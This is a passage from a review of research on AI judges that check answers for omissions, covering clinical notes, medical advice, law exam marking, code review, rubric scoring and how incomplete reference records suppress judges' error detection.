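| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The cutoffs didn't transfer from constructed notes to real ones. A constructed note lacks one known fact, while a real note may lack several, and list-then-check found about twice as many absent facts per note in the real ones. Some of the flags counted as false alarms are probably correct, because the panel may have missed omissions in the notes it cleared.

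The whole-answer judge did better here than its results on the constructed notes suggested. It flagged notes with omissions at three times the rate of clean notes and stayed just within the 10% limit, so it met the study's standard for usable detection. That doesn't prove it noticed the omissions, because many of the 87 notes also contained other errors that could have lowered their scores.

When the researchers reset the single prompt's cutoff using the real notes, it had a 32.2% detection rate and a 5.2% false-alarm rate, a better balance than the whole-answer judge's. They measured these rates on the same notes they used to choose the cutoff, so results on new notes would probably be somewhat worse. They didn't adjust the rule for list-then-check, so it has not been shown to keep false alarms below 10% on real notes.

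List-then-check often found the right fact. In 34 of the 45 omission notes it flagged, at least one fact it named matched an omission the panel had verified. The researchers counted matches by shared words and call the figure indicative. The evidence also isn't fully independent, because Claude Opus 5 both extracted the facts here and helped find the candidate errors in the companion study.

### A different judge model

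With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the version that gave one score for accuracy and completeness still did better on commissions (0.961) than on omissions (0.683). But it was usable on single notes, detecting 19.9% of omissions with 2.1% false alarms. With GPT-5.4, the same version had detected 4.7% with 5.7% false alarms.

When the researchers flagged every note that Gemini scored below 10, detection rose to 44.9%, with 9.6% false alarms. That detection rate is higher than either of the methods above achieved with GPT-5.4 on the same notes, and it took only one call with an ordinary prompt. The researchers chose the cutoff after seeing the scores, and warn that it may not work elsewhere. Still, the result is good evidence that a whole-answer judge can detect when an answer omits something from its source document.

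List-then-check still had an advantage when Gemini did the checking, but a smaller one. On the held-out notes, it detected 22.1% of omissions, compared with 16.5% for the plain Gemini judge, and both had a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Users can't switch Gemini's reasoning off entirely, so it is unclear how much of Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 came from reasoning and how much from other differences between the models.

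Both models still detected wrong statements much more reliably than missing ones, so the general finding holds. How much a developer gains from list-then-check depends on the model and on how much it can reason. Composo sells evaluation tools, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary judges fall short. The team has published the constructed notes, the prompts and the judgements on those notes, so others can check the main results. It did not publish the scribes' notes because of the products' terms of service.

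### Human reviewers

Fox and colleagues didn't test people on their notes, but for comparison they cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the planted factual errors. So people may miss many omissions, but unlike the judges, they may be no worse at detecting omissions than other errors.

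This comparison is only suggestive, because messages to patients are a different task from clinical notes and the studies used different kinds of omission. The similar percentages therefore don't show that list-then-check matches a physician. Other published figures for people are higher. In one study, clinicians with the source document found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of missing words in reports, an easier task because the sentence itself can reveal the gap.

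### Other ways to find omissions in summaries

List-then-check needs a way to decide which facts belong in the answer. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) bases this decision on clinicians' past choices instead of a written grading scale. The researchers trained a model on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used, to predict which sentences of a patient's record a clinician would include. Their system then reports the high-scoring sentences that an AI summary doesn't cover. It predicted clinicians' choices better than a prompted judge did, and cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary.

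Detecting omissions takes more than predicting what clinicians include. A model trained to predict this may also learn to leave out what clinicians habitually forget. The 98 reference notes suggest that this could be a serious problem, at least for consultation notes.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) tests whether a summary depends on a particular fact in the source. Changing that fact in the source should greatly lower the probability a language model gives the summary if the summary includes the fact, and have less effect if it doesn't. In 80 matched pairs of summaries, one with the fact and one without, this measure had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 with four open-weight models. These are well above the whole-answer judges' AUCs on clinical notes, but the task is easier because the method starts from a named fact, while the judges had to find the missing one. The method could replace the checking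 step in list-then-check, but the list would still have to come from elsewhere. The measure also became much less reliable after rewording that preserved the meaning, so it partly tracks the source's wording.

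## Expert answers with no source to check against

In the tests on clinical notes, every missing fact was in the judge's prompt, but people often ask experts questions that come with no such document. In an example from one of DeLucia and colleagues' judge prompts, a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant asks about itching on her hands and feet. The answer calls this a common complaint and suggests a moisturiser and warm baths, but doesn't mention cholestasis of pregnancy, a condition that can cause stillbirth. A judge will detect the omission only if it can connect the symptom with the condition without a source document.

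### Judging medical advice

DeLucia and colleagues found AUCs of 0.49 to 0.66 for this kind of judgement on two collections of medical answers. For one of them, MedExpert, clinicians wrote 108 questions on prenatal care and young adults' mental health, and five language models answered each one. Clinicians then listed what each answer omitted and graded the possible harm as mild, moderate, severe or life-threatening. The researchers counted an answer as complete if none of its omissions risked more than mild harm. By that standard, 34% of the 540 answers were incomplete.

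HealthBench is a collection of invented health conversations, with criteria that clinicians wrote for each question. The researchers used 1,281 questions from lay users, each with an answer that HealthBench labels "ideal". HealthBench has no verdicts on whether these answers are complete, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 check each one against the clinicians' criteria. They counted an answer as complete if it met at least three quarters of the criteria, and 77% of the "ideal" answers fell below that threshold.

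The judges used three scoring schemes:

- A three-point scale for whether the answer omits something of great clinical significance, something of little significance, or nothing.
- A five-point scale based on how much harm an omission could do, with a description of each level.
- A checklist for the specific question, where the score is the share of items that the answer covers. On HealthBench the judge used the clinicians' criteria. On MedExpert it first wrote its own list, averaging six items, after seeing the criteria for two similar HealthBench questions.

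For the two scales, the researchers also tried a longer prompt, in which they gave the judge graded examples and told it to list what a doctor would consider and then state what the answer left out. The three judges were Llama 3.3-70B, an open-weight general model; OpenBioLLM-70B, a version of Llama with extra medical training; and GPT-5 Mini, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-5. The table shows their AUCs.

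| Scoring scheme | MedExpert: Llama | MedExpert: OpenBioLLM | MedExpert: GPT-5 Mini | HealthBench: Llama | HealthBench: OpenBioLLM | HealthBench: GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point scale | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Three-point scale, longer prompt | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Five-point scale | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Five-point scale, longer prompt | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
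| Checklist written by the judge | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | – | – | – |

The medical training didn't help, and on MedExpert, where clinicians had assessed every answer themselves, no judge exceeded 0.56.

Scores like these save clinicians almost no work. Suppose clinicians read only the answers that the judge scores lowest, and want to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, or about 165 of the 184 in MedExpert. DeLucia and colleagues calculate that the clinicians would have to read 90% to 92% of all the answers, which is about as many as if they picked answers at random.

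The most surprising result is that the checklist did no better than chance on MedExpert at separating the answers that clinicians passed from those they failed. On clinical notes, listing the facts first had worked much better than giving an overall score, but there the transcript limited what could go on the list. On MedExpert, the judge had to decide from its own knowledge what a patient needed to hear. With a checklist, GPT-5 Mini flagged essentially every answer. It caught 100% of the incomplete ones, but only 34% of the answers it flagged were incomplete, the same share as in the whole collection.

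The longer prompt mostly made the judges stricter. With the five-point scale on HealthBench, GPT-5 Mini's detection rate rose from 68% to 84%, but the published precision figures imply that its false-alarm rate rose from about 37% to 66%, and its AUC fell slightly. DeLucia and colleagues conclude that such prompts change the cutoff without making judges better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. GPT-5 Mini's results fit that conclusion, but Llama's AUC on the three-point scale rose from 0.53 to 0.63. With the short prompt, Llama had flagged only 4% of the incomplete answers. Ties count half in the AUC, so a judge that gives nearly every answer a passing score stays close to 0.5 even if it can distinguish the answers better than its scores show.

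None of the three judges was among the strongest models of 2026. GPT-5 Mini's 0.66, which the paper calls a performance ceiling, is only the best result among these three. On clinical notes, replacing GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3.1 Pro considerably improved an ordinary whole-answer judge, so a stronger model might also do better on medical advice. The experiment shows that popular models from 2024 and 2025 could not do this job, and that neither a finer scale nor medical training was enough to fix that.

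### Labels that a model helped to make

The table omits checklist results for HealthBench because DeLucia and colleagues consider them circular. GPT-4.1 had produced the labels by checking each answer against the clinicians' criteria, and the judges then checked the same answers against the same criteria. The resulting AUCs, 0.85 to 0.93, were far above all the others, but they show only that four models largely agree on whether a given item is in an answer. A judge might still disagree with a clinician who read the answer as a whole.

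The same labels affect the other HealthBench results in the opposite direction. When GPT-4.1 wrongly decides that an answer lacks an item, a judge that correctly passes the answer loses credit. GPT-4.1 agreed with clinicians better than any other grader in HealthBench's original tests, but its F1 against their judgements was only 0.79. So wrong labels probably account for some of the gap between 0.66 and a perfect score. GPT-4.1's errors can't explain the even lower AUCs on MedExpert, where no model made the labels.

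The cutoff for "complete" is also a choice. In the paper's main text, a MedExpert answer can have mild omissions and still count as complete, and a HealthBench answer must meet three quarters of the criteria. An appendix instead requires no omissions on MedExpert and every criterion on HealthBench. The 34% and 77% figures match the main text's definitions, and the stricter ones would presumably have made more answers incomplete. Even the "ideal" answers usually failed the more lenient test, so either these answers are poor or clinicians write more criteria than they would cover in a good answer.

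### Missing an omission or excusing it

A judge can correctly rate an answer incomplete without identifying what an expert found missing. In one case, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights, and both the clinician and the judge rated the answer incomplete. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on her abdomen. The judge's criticism was that the answer left out when to stop exercising and which conditions, such as pre-eclampsia, rule out weightlifting. A developer who used that criticism to rewrite the answer would have lengthened it without adding the clinician's warning.

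To see how common this was, DeLucia and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini compare the judge's and clinician's explanations whenever both agreed that an answer was incomplete. In 24.6% of 8,725 such pairs, the judge had named the clinician's core concerns. The explanations partly overlapped in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. The comparison did not penalize extra omissions, so a judge could have scored well by listing many.

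The 24.6% figure is imprecise. A full match required the judge to name all or nearly all of the clinician's concerns, so a judge that found one of two serious omissions was counted in the 45.2%. GPT-5 Mini, which compared the explanations, was also one of the judges being compared. The researchers say they excluded the circular checklist results from this analysis, but their published counts total 27,135 judgements, and the maximum without those results is 23,472. A judge that works through the clinicians' own criteria is more likely to name the omissions the clinicians identified, so the share of full matches may be even lower for judges without a list.

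When the verdicts differed, the researchers used GPT-5 Mini again to sort the disagreements by cause. This separates cases where the judge missed an omission from cases where it identified the omission but rated its importance differently, which an AUC combines.

| Verdicts | Judge failed to notice | Judge and clinician weighed it differently |
|---|---|---|
| Judge "complete", clinician "incomplete" (8,759 cases) | The judge's explanation shows no awareness of the omission (49–77%, depending on the scoring scheme) | The judge mentions the gap but calls it minor, thinks the existing advice is enough, or accepts "consult your doctor" in place of specific warnings |
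| Judge "incomplete", clinician "complete" (3,440 cases) | – | The judge objects to a gap that the clinician considers inessential (50–81%), wants specialist detail, or wants emergency warnings for a question that isn't urgent |

By these figures, outright misses account for 35% to 55% of the disagreements. Much of the rest is about how important a gap is. A judge with more medical knowledge would make fewer outright misses, but it might flag even more gaps that clinicians consider inessential.

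With the longer prompt, some cases where the judge had missed an omission became cases where it saw the omission but underrated it. On the three-point scale, the share of wrongly passed answers in which the judge missed the omission fell from 77.0% to 49.9%, while the share in which it saw but underrated the omission rose by 27.3 percentage points. The leading models that marked the Thai bar exam made a similar mistake when they named the missing legal provision but still passed the answer.

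This breakdown assumes that the clinician's verdict is always correct. If a clinician forgot something important and the judge mentioned it, the classifier would record the judge as objecting to an inessential gap. The classifier put fewer than 0.1% of the wrongly passed answers in the one category for doubtful criticisms by the clinician, and DeLucia and colleagues take this as a sign that the clinicians' criticisms were well founded. But they instructed the classifier to use that category sparingly, so the low figure is weak evidence.

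### Experts who disagree with each other

If two experts disagree about what an answer must contain, no judge can match both. Suppose one lawyer considers automatic renewal a problem for the client and another considers it normal. If a contract review doesn't mention the renewal, the first lawyer will find the review incomplete, but the second may not.

Disagreement between experts limits how well any judge can appear to do. In a set of 100 reviews, lawyer A might call 50 incomplete, and lawyer B might reverse the verdict on 10 of those and 10 of the others. A judge that matched A's verdicts perfectly would then have a detection rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and an AUC of 0.80 when tested against B's. For disagreement alone to lower the AUC to 0.56, the best result on MedExpert, the two experts would have to differ on 44 of the 100 reviews, compared with about 50 if they tossed coins.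 DeLucia and colleagues don't report how often two clinicians agreed, but disagreement seems unlikely to be the whole explanation for the low AUC.

In a 2024 experiment, Clemens Hufeld had 23 graders mark the same 15 beginners' exams in German law on a scale from 0 to 18 (cited in Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026, which presents *BenGER*, a benchmark for legal reasoning). On average, the highest and lowest marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart. Only 42% of the marks were within one point of the answer's average. An answer needs 4 points to pass, so differences this large can decide whether a student fails.

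Nagl and colleagues found similar disagreement among their own reviewers. Three reviewers independently marked each of 45 exam solutions out of 100, without knowing whether a person, a person using AI or a language model had written it. The highest and lowest of the three marks differed by 23.9 points on average, although all the reviewers used the same marking scheme. The marks are for overall quality, so the disagreement may be partly about what an answer must contain and partly about how well it argues the points it does contain.

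### Marking law exams

Because the reviewers disagreed so much, Nagl and colleagues asked whether a judge's marks differ from people's marks more than people's differ from each other. Their main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, received the exam question, a reference solution and the answer. Its marks correlated at 0.76 with the average of the three reviewers' marks and differed from that average by a mean of 10.8 points. If reviewers' marks are roughly normally distributed, a spread of 23.9 points among three people implies that a fourth person would typically differ from their average by about 13 points. By this rough estimate, the judge was at least as close to the reviewers as another reviewer would have been.

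A stricter test is whether the judge could replace one of the five people who did the blind reviewing. On solutions written by people, with or without AI, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each did as well as three of the five, which was enough to pass. Four other judges failed. The result is very uncertain because each reviewer marked at most 21 solutions, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini runs from 15% to 95% of reviewers. Agreement was also weaker, with a correlation of 0.64, on the 15 solutions written by language models, which are the kind a developer would usually want to judge.

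Only part of the judge's score concerns completeness. The judge marks ten aspects of each solution, and one of them, worth 10 of the 100 points, is whether it identifies the legal issues. A solution that identifies every essential issue gets 9 or 10 points, one that misses a single essential issue gets 5 to 7, and one that misses several gets 4 or fewer. Missing one essential issue may therefore lower this score by as little as 2 points, although the solution could also lose marks elsewhere for handling the main problem badly. A solution that discusses many irrelevant topics also gets 4 or fewer, so a low issue score doesn't always mean that an issue was missed.

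The judge and the reviewers agreed relatively well about issue identification on human-written solutions, but less well on model-written ones. The judge had a reference solution that showed which issues to look for. *BenGER* therefore shows that a judge can recognise many missing issues when given an expert's solution, but not whether it could identify them without one.

A reference didn't help nearly as much in the test on the Polish procurement exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, GPT-4o had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis when it marked the judgments written by three models.

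| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee, legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o gave much higher marks than the committee and barely distinguished between the three models. The committee considered Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model, far worse than the others. The judgment Bielik wrote lacked a complete header, signatures and proper identification of the parties, and it didn't address key allegations. On the criterion for a judgment's essential elements, worth 20 points, the committee gave Bielik 1 point and GPT-4o gave it 15.

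None of the eight criteria measures omissions, so the scores don't show how many omissions GPT-4o missed. Many of the committee's objections were about wrong statements, such as citations of provisions that don't exist. The judgments also seemed legally sound at first, even to the committee members, who changed their minds when they read them closely. A judge that relies on how professional a text looks would give all three judgments high marks.

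The contrast with the German results doesn't show that Polish law is harder to judge. GPT-4o is an older model than GPT-5.4-mini, its marking instructions described each criterion only briefly, and it marked only three answers, all to the same case. The committee's own standard isn't entirely clear. According to the paper, the committee criticised Claude for naming one adjudicator where the case required three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several where the case required one. Both models had decided the same case, so at least one of these criticisms, or the paper's account of it, must be wrong.

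### Finding every error in a program

Programmers may disagree less about whether a line of code is wrong, but somebody still has to know how many errors a program contains to tell whether a review found them all. In *Beyond Blind Spots*, Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025) tested judges that IBM uses to review programs in COBOL, a decades-old language still used in many business systems. They had a language model write 100 programs, each with several subtle errors, and human experts confirmed that the intended errors were there. Four judges, based on models such as DeepSeek-v3 and gpt-oss-120b, then reviewed the programs.

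On their own, the judges found about 45% to 63% of the errors. The researchers then gave them hints from a tool that searches a program for known types of error. Each hint briefly described one problem in the program. With hints, the judges found 48% to 74.1% of the errors, depending on the judge and how firmly the prompt told it to address the hints. Most of the gain came from errors that the tool had found and the judge had previously missed. With the better prompt, two of the judges confirmed more than 90% of the errors the tool had found.

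These percentages are probably too high, because Fandina and colleagues didn't know the true number of errors and estimated it by combining the errors the tool found with those the judge found without hints. Suppose a program has 20 errors, and the judge finds 6 and the tool finds 8, including 3 that both find. The estimated total is 6 + 8 − 3 = 11, so the judge appears to have found 6 of 11, or 55%, when it really found 30%. If the judge reported an error that didn't exist, that could also count toward both the total and the judge's successes. McAleese and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using planted bugs.

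The researchers suspect that hints also made the judges pay less attention to everything else, because each judge's report with hints included only 45% to 70% of the errors it had reported without them. But a judge may report different errors each time it reads a program, and the researchers didn't run the judges twice without hints to see how much of the drop would have happened anyway. They also used one of the four judge models, gpt-oss-120b, to decide whether two reports described the same error.

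Some of the errors were omissions in the programs, such as a file operation with no check that it had succeeded. The researchers observed that the judges had trouble noticing when something important was missing, but gave no separate detection rate for omissions. The percentages measure how complete the judge's list of errors is, counting both wrong lines and missing ones.

The tool could report a missing check only because an expert had already written down that it should be there. To build the tool, Fandina and colleagues had two judges review an earlier set of 100 programs, and experts went through the results to find what the judges had missed. They turned these findings into more than 30 error types, each with a pattern the tool could search for. The same language model wrote both the earlier programs and the test programs, so the test probably contained many errors of the types the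 experts had already seen. The tool would give no hint about other types of error, and the estimated total would omit any that the judge also missed.

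## The case for judging against a list, and what the list leaves out

One view is that a judge can check completeness reliably only against a list, as IBM's tool does. Someone first writes down what the answer should contain, and the judge then looks for each item. Models recognise items more reliably than they come up with the list themselves.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2 judged answers far better when given a list of criteria, though the criteria covered more than completeness. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference, selected to be hard for judges, often because the worse answer is longer or better formatted. For each instruction, annotators wrote two to ten yes/no criteria without seeing the answers. GPT-5.1 chose the better answer in 51.5% of pairs without the criteria, close to chance, and in 82.9%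 with them. DeepSeek-v3.2 went from 38.8% to 84.9%.

The judges still made mistakes with a good rubric. In one case, a judge noted that an answer lacked the complete replacement code the rubric required, then preferred that answer for its better explanation.

### How a rubric score works

Most rubric scores are weighted shares. *Autorubric* (2026) describes the scheme used in ResearcherBench, for which AI researchers wrote 931 criteria covering 65 questions. A criterion is worth 1 point for a nice-to-have detail, 2 for a supporting point and 3 for a core finding. Other rubrics also have criteria with negative points, for things an answer should avoid. If $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 when the judge finds that the answer fits the criterion and 0 otherwise, then

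$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}.$$

Suppose a lawyer writes this rubric for the contract review:

| Criterion | Number of criteria | Points each |
|---|---|---|
| Names a serious problem, such as the unlimited liability | 3 | 3 |
| Names an ordinary problem | 5 | 2 |
| Names a minor problem | 1 | 1 |
| Reports a harmless clause as a problem | 1 | −2 |

The highest possible total is 9 + 10 + 1 = 20. A review that finds every listed problem except the unlimited liability, and misreads one harmless clause, scores (17 − 2)/20 = 0.75. If it had missed the minor problem instead, it would have scored (19 − 2)/20 = 0.85. The judge doesn't have to think of the unlimited liability or decide how much it matters, because the lawyer has already listed and weighted it.

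### HealthBench

The largest test of this approach in medicine is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the benchmark's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026). A grading model checks each criterion separately, and the formula above combines these judgments into a score.

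Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many. OpenAI tested the grader by comparing its verdicts with physicians' verdicts on the consensus criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) counts 29,511 answers and 60,896 physician grades in this data. The usual measure of agreement is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.709 for the grader, GPT-4.1. Physicians scored 0.57 to 0.73 against each other, depending on the conversation's theme, so the grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

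DeLucia and colleagues give 0.79 for the same grader. The lower figure fits better with a later check in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark. In that check, graders reached 0.667 to 0.674 on 52 of the original conversations, and the physicians' agreement with each other was 0.728. None of these comparisons covers the criteria written for single conversations, which made up 85% of the criteria in the sample that *Does the Citation Matter?* used.

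Disagreements about single criteria can also add up to large differences in the score. For *JHealthBench-L*, pairs of physicians applied the same rubric to the same answers. They agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, but their resulting scores differed by 0.235 on average, where a perfect answer scores 1. Even with the same list, two experts may disagree about whether a vague sentence in the answer meets a criterion.

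Required content seems to cause more of this trouble than forbidden content. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, measured chance-corrected agreement between GPT-5 and physicians. Agreement was 0.768 on criteria for what the answer should contain and 0.920 on criteria for what it should avoid. Part of the difference may arise because most answers avoid most of the listed mistakes, which makes agreement on those criteria easy.

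### Research reports

Other benchmarks use rubrics to grade long research reports. For *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three financial analysts with about ten years' experience and three language models judged in 4,052 cases whether a report met a particular criterion. On average, a model agreed with an analyst 84.8% of the time (kappa 0.694), and two analysts agreed with each other 81.1% of the time (kappa 0.622).

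*FinResearchBench II* then keeps only the criteria on which all three models agree. This makes the scores more repeatable, but it shortens the list. If the models can't agree on whether a report takes a company's debts seriously enough, that requirement may disappear from the rubric even though an analyst would insist on it.

*DRBench Pro* (2026) compares whole scores, rather than single verdicts, with expert ratings. Three experts rated 72 reports by six AI systems for breadth, depth and overall quality, and the benchmark's scores had rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.83 with their average ratings. This is good evidence that the scores reflect what experts notice when they read a report, but weaker evidence that the rubrics list everything a report should contain, because an expert rating breadth may overlook the same gaps as the people who wrote the rubric.

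### A list with nine of the twelve problems

The lawyer's rubric lists nine problems, but the contract has 12. Gaps like this are common even in careful expert work, as the discrepancies in the clinicians' reference notes showed. The table gives the scores of five reviews, none of which mistakes a harmless clause for a problem. In the last column, the judge deducts 2 points for each problem that isn't in the rubric, treating it as false.

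| Problems the review finds | Recall | Score | Score if unlisted problems count as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 9 listed | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All 9 listed and the 3 unlisted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 8 listed (all except the unlimited liability) | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The 5 ordinary ones and the 3 unlisted | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Only the 3 unlisted | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

The first review gets a perfect score although it omits a quarter of the problems. The third and fourth reviews each find eight real problems, but their scores differ widely, partly because of the weights and partly because three of the fourth review's findings get no points. If the judge treats the list as exhaustive, the only complete review scores lower than a review that omits three problems.

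Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied how judges treat correct items that aren't on the list. They used short factual questions, for which the list is a set of accepted answers. In their development data, 26 answers were factually correct but counted as wrong under the list. Judges that saw only the list gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges that also received facts retrieved from Wikipedia gave them 0.65 to 0.78. In a separate sample, the researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers that the dataset marks wrong are correct.

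Feng and colleagues therefore built a grader, FactForm, that normally gives full credit when an answer matches the list and otherwise checks independent evidence. The evidence comes from searches based on the question alone, so a persuasive answer can't influence it. On new answers, FactForm took an average of 0.08 off the score of a correct answer, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for three judges that used only the list. But it gave wrong answers more credit than the strictest of those judges (0.07 against 0.03).

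The same approach would help with the second review in the table. A judge could check each unlisted problem against the contract and at least avoid penalising the review for real ones. But this wouldn't show that the first review is incomplete, because that review contains no unlisted problems to check.

### Lists written by models and by experts

Expert rubrics are expensive, so developers often have a model write the rubric instead. In *RubricBench*, model-written rubrics helped much less than human-written ones. With its own rubrics, GPT-5.1 chose the better answer in 54.6% of pairs, only about 3 points more than with none. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.4% with its own rubrics and 82.5% with the human-written ones.

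Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also compared the lists directly and found that five methods of writing rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. One instruction asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and request it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic but omitted this requirement, so the judge preferred an answer that had assumed a rate of 3%.

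Writing more criteria didn't fix this. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy was 48.0% when the researchers sampled four rubrics and 46.8% when they sampled 32. Adding human criteria did help, and raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 75.4% with two criteria to 85.3% with eight.

Between 54% and 76% of the models' criteria matched no human criterion, and the researchers call these hallucinated. That label is too harsh, because the annotators deliberately listed only essential conditions and a senior reviewer removed any they didn't agree on. A model's extra criterion may be sensible even though it isn't on the human list, like the three extra problems in the contract. The accuracy figures are better evidence against the models' rubrics because they don't depend on how the researchers matched the criteria.

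Another option is to show a model expert rubrics for similar questions. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that this made the generated criteria closer to the experts' in wording, but not clearly in meaning.

### Combining many lists

If different models leave out different items, combining their lists should leave fewer gaps. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, reports that rubrics written by one model are fairly consistent with each other but differ considerably from those written by other models, so combining them could help.

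Researchers who test search engines have used a similar method, *pooling*, since the 1990s. Nobody can read millions of documents to find all the relevant ones, so assessors read only those that at least one competing system ranked near the top. Everything outside this pool usually counts as irrelevant. This is known to bias the results against systems that didn't contribute to the pool, because they get no credit for relevant documents that every contributor missed. To estimate the bias, researchers can remove from the pool the documents that only one contributor found and see how far that contributor's score falls.

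A pooled rubric has the same weakness. Suppose the nine-item list came from combining three models' reviews of the contract. A fourth model that found only the other three problems would score 0, even though its review would be the most useful addition to the existing ones.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, tested a related method on legal due diligence, the checks that a buyer's lawyers make before an acquisition. They had GPT-5.6 Sol run four searches of the same documents, rather than combining different models. One search went through the contract provisions, another followed each person or company across documents, a third started from stated facts, and a fourth was unrestricted. A further step added missing details, such as amounts and dates, to the criteria. They then compared the combined criteria with senior lawyers' rubrics for four tasks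 they hadn't used in development.

On average, the combined pools contained 87.6% of the lawyers' criteria. Averaged over the three types of task, they contained 87.2%, compared with 78.2% when the same model wrote its rubric in one call. Each new way of searching added between 6 and 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria in the existing ways added at most 1.5. Repeated lists had also added little in the synonym experiment. On two tasks, adding the one-call rubric to the pool raised recall from 89.5% to 93.4%, so the pool had missed some criteria that the simpler method found.

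The one-call rubrics did much better here than the generated rubrics in *RubricBench*. The legal tasks came with documents that contained most of the necessary facts, and the model was newer. The two studies also used different rules for deciding whether two criteria match. Karkehabadi and colleagues had the model that wrote the criteria also judge the matches, with no human check, so their figures may be too high.

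The pools were also far too long to use whole. Each had between 336 and 478 criteria, while the lawyers' rubrics had between 58 and 73. To pick the best criteria, the researchers ranked each one by its similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool, on the theory that an important requirement comes up repeatedly. The top 60 contained only 34.9% of the lawyers' criteria. When 60 were selected using the lawyers' rubric as a guide, the figure was 87.6%, so most of the missing criteria were in the pool but ranked too low.

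The ranking method explains much of this failure. If a pool has 20 versions of "the liability is unlimited" and one mention of a conflict with the price list, the 20 versions rank at the top because they resemble each other, and the mention of the conflict ranks at the bottom. Asking a language model to prune the pool did worse than leaving it unpruned. But if the judge used the whole pool, it would mark good reviews down for omitting points that no lawyer would require. Flagging every supporting fact in clinical notes produced similar false alarms.

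### When an incomplete record hides an error

A gap in a list might be harmless if the judge can still notice the missing item itself. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice missing items when they receive an incomplete record. They chose 48 cases from the official index of internet standards, which records when one document replaces another. For each case, they wrote an answer that wrongly cites the old document after its replacement, and asked a judge to check it.

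The judge always saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. No sentence in this material stated that one document had replaced the other, but the judge could infer it by comparing the texts. In some conditions, the judge also received a line from a record of replacements. The researchers counted an error as caught only if the judge said that the cited document had been replaced, and didn't count general complaints about the answer.

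With a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, as a simple lookup would. The researchers then removed half the links from the record, so that it listed 24 of the replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts alone | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
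|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Gemini received both texts in every condition, yet the incomplete record reduced its catches from 23 to 1. In all 23 cases it missed, it passed the answer without comment. The other judges also lost catches and gained none. When the researchers removed a different random half of the links, the drop recurred for all four judges (from 22 to 4 for Gemini), although the two halves shared 12 links.

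A record can keep judges from making a finding even when everything in it is true. With "no replacement recorded", which is true, the judges made far fewer catches than with the texts alone. The results with "in force" don't establish this, because that label is false for a replaced document and the judges could have believed it.

A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude. Labelling the record as unverified had a similar effect. The improvement was statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5, but not for Claude, which had lost only 8 catches. Gemma recovered at most 5 of its 13 lost catches.

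With the warning, the judges caught errors again, but they also raised false alarms again. To measure false alarms, the researchers wrote 48 correct answers citing a document that a newer one had updated but not replaced. Given only the texts, Gemini wrongly objected to six of these answers and GPT-5.5 to eight. With the incomplete record, which was right about these documents, neither judge objected to any. When the warning was added, they again objected to six and eight. The warning seems to have made the judges ignore the record rather than weigh it against the texts.

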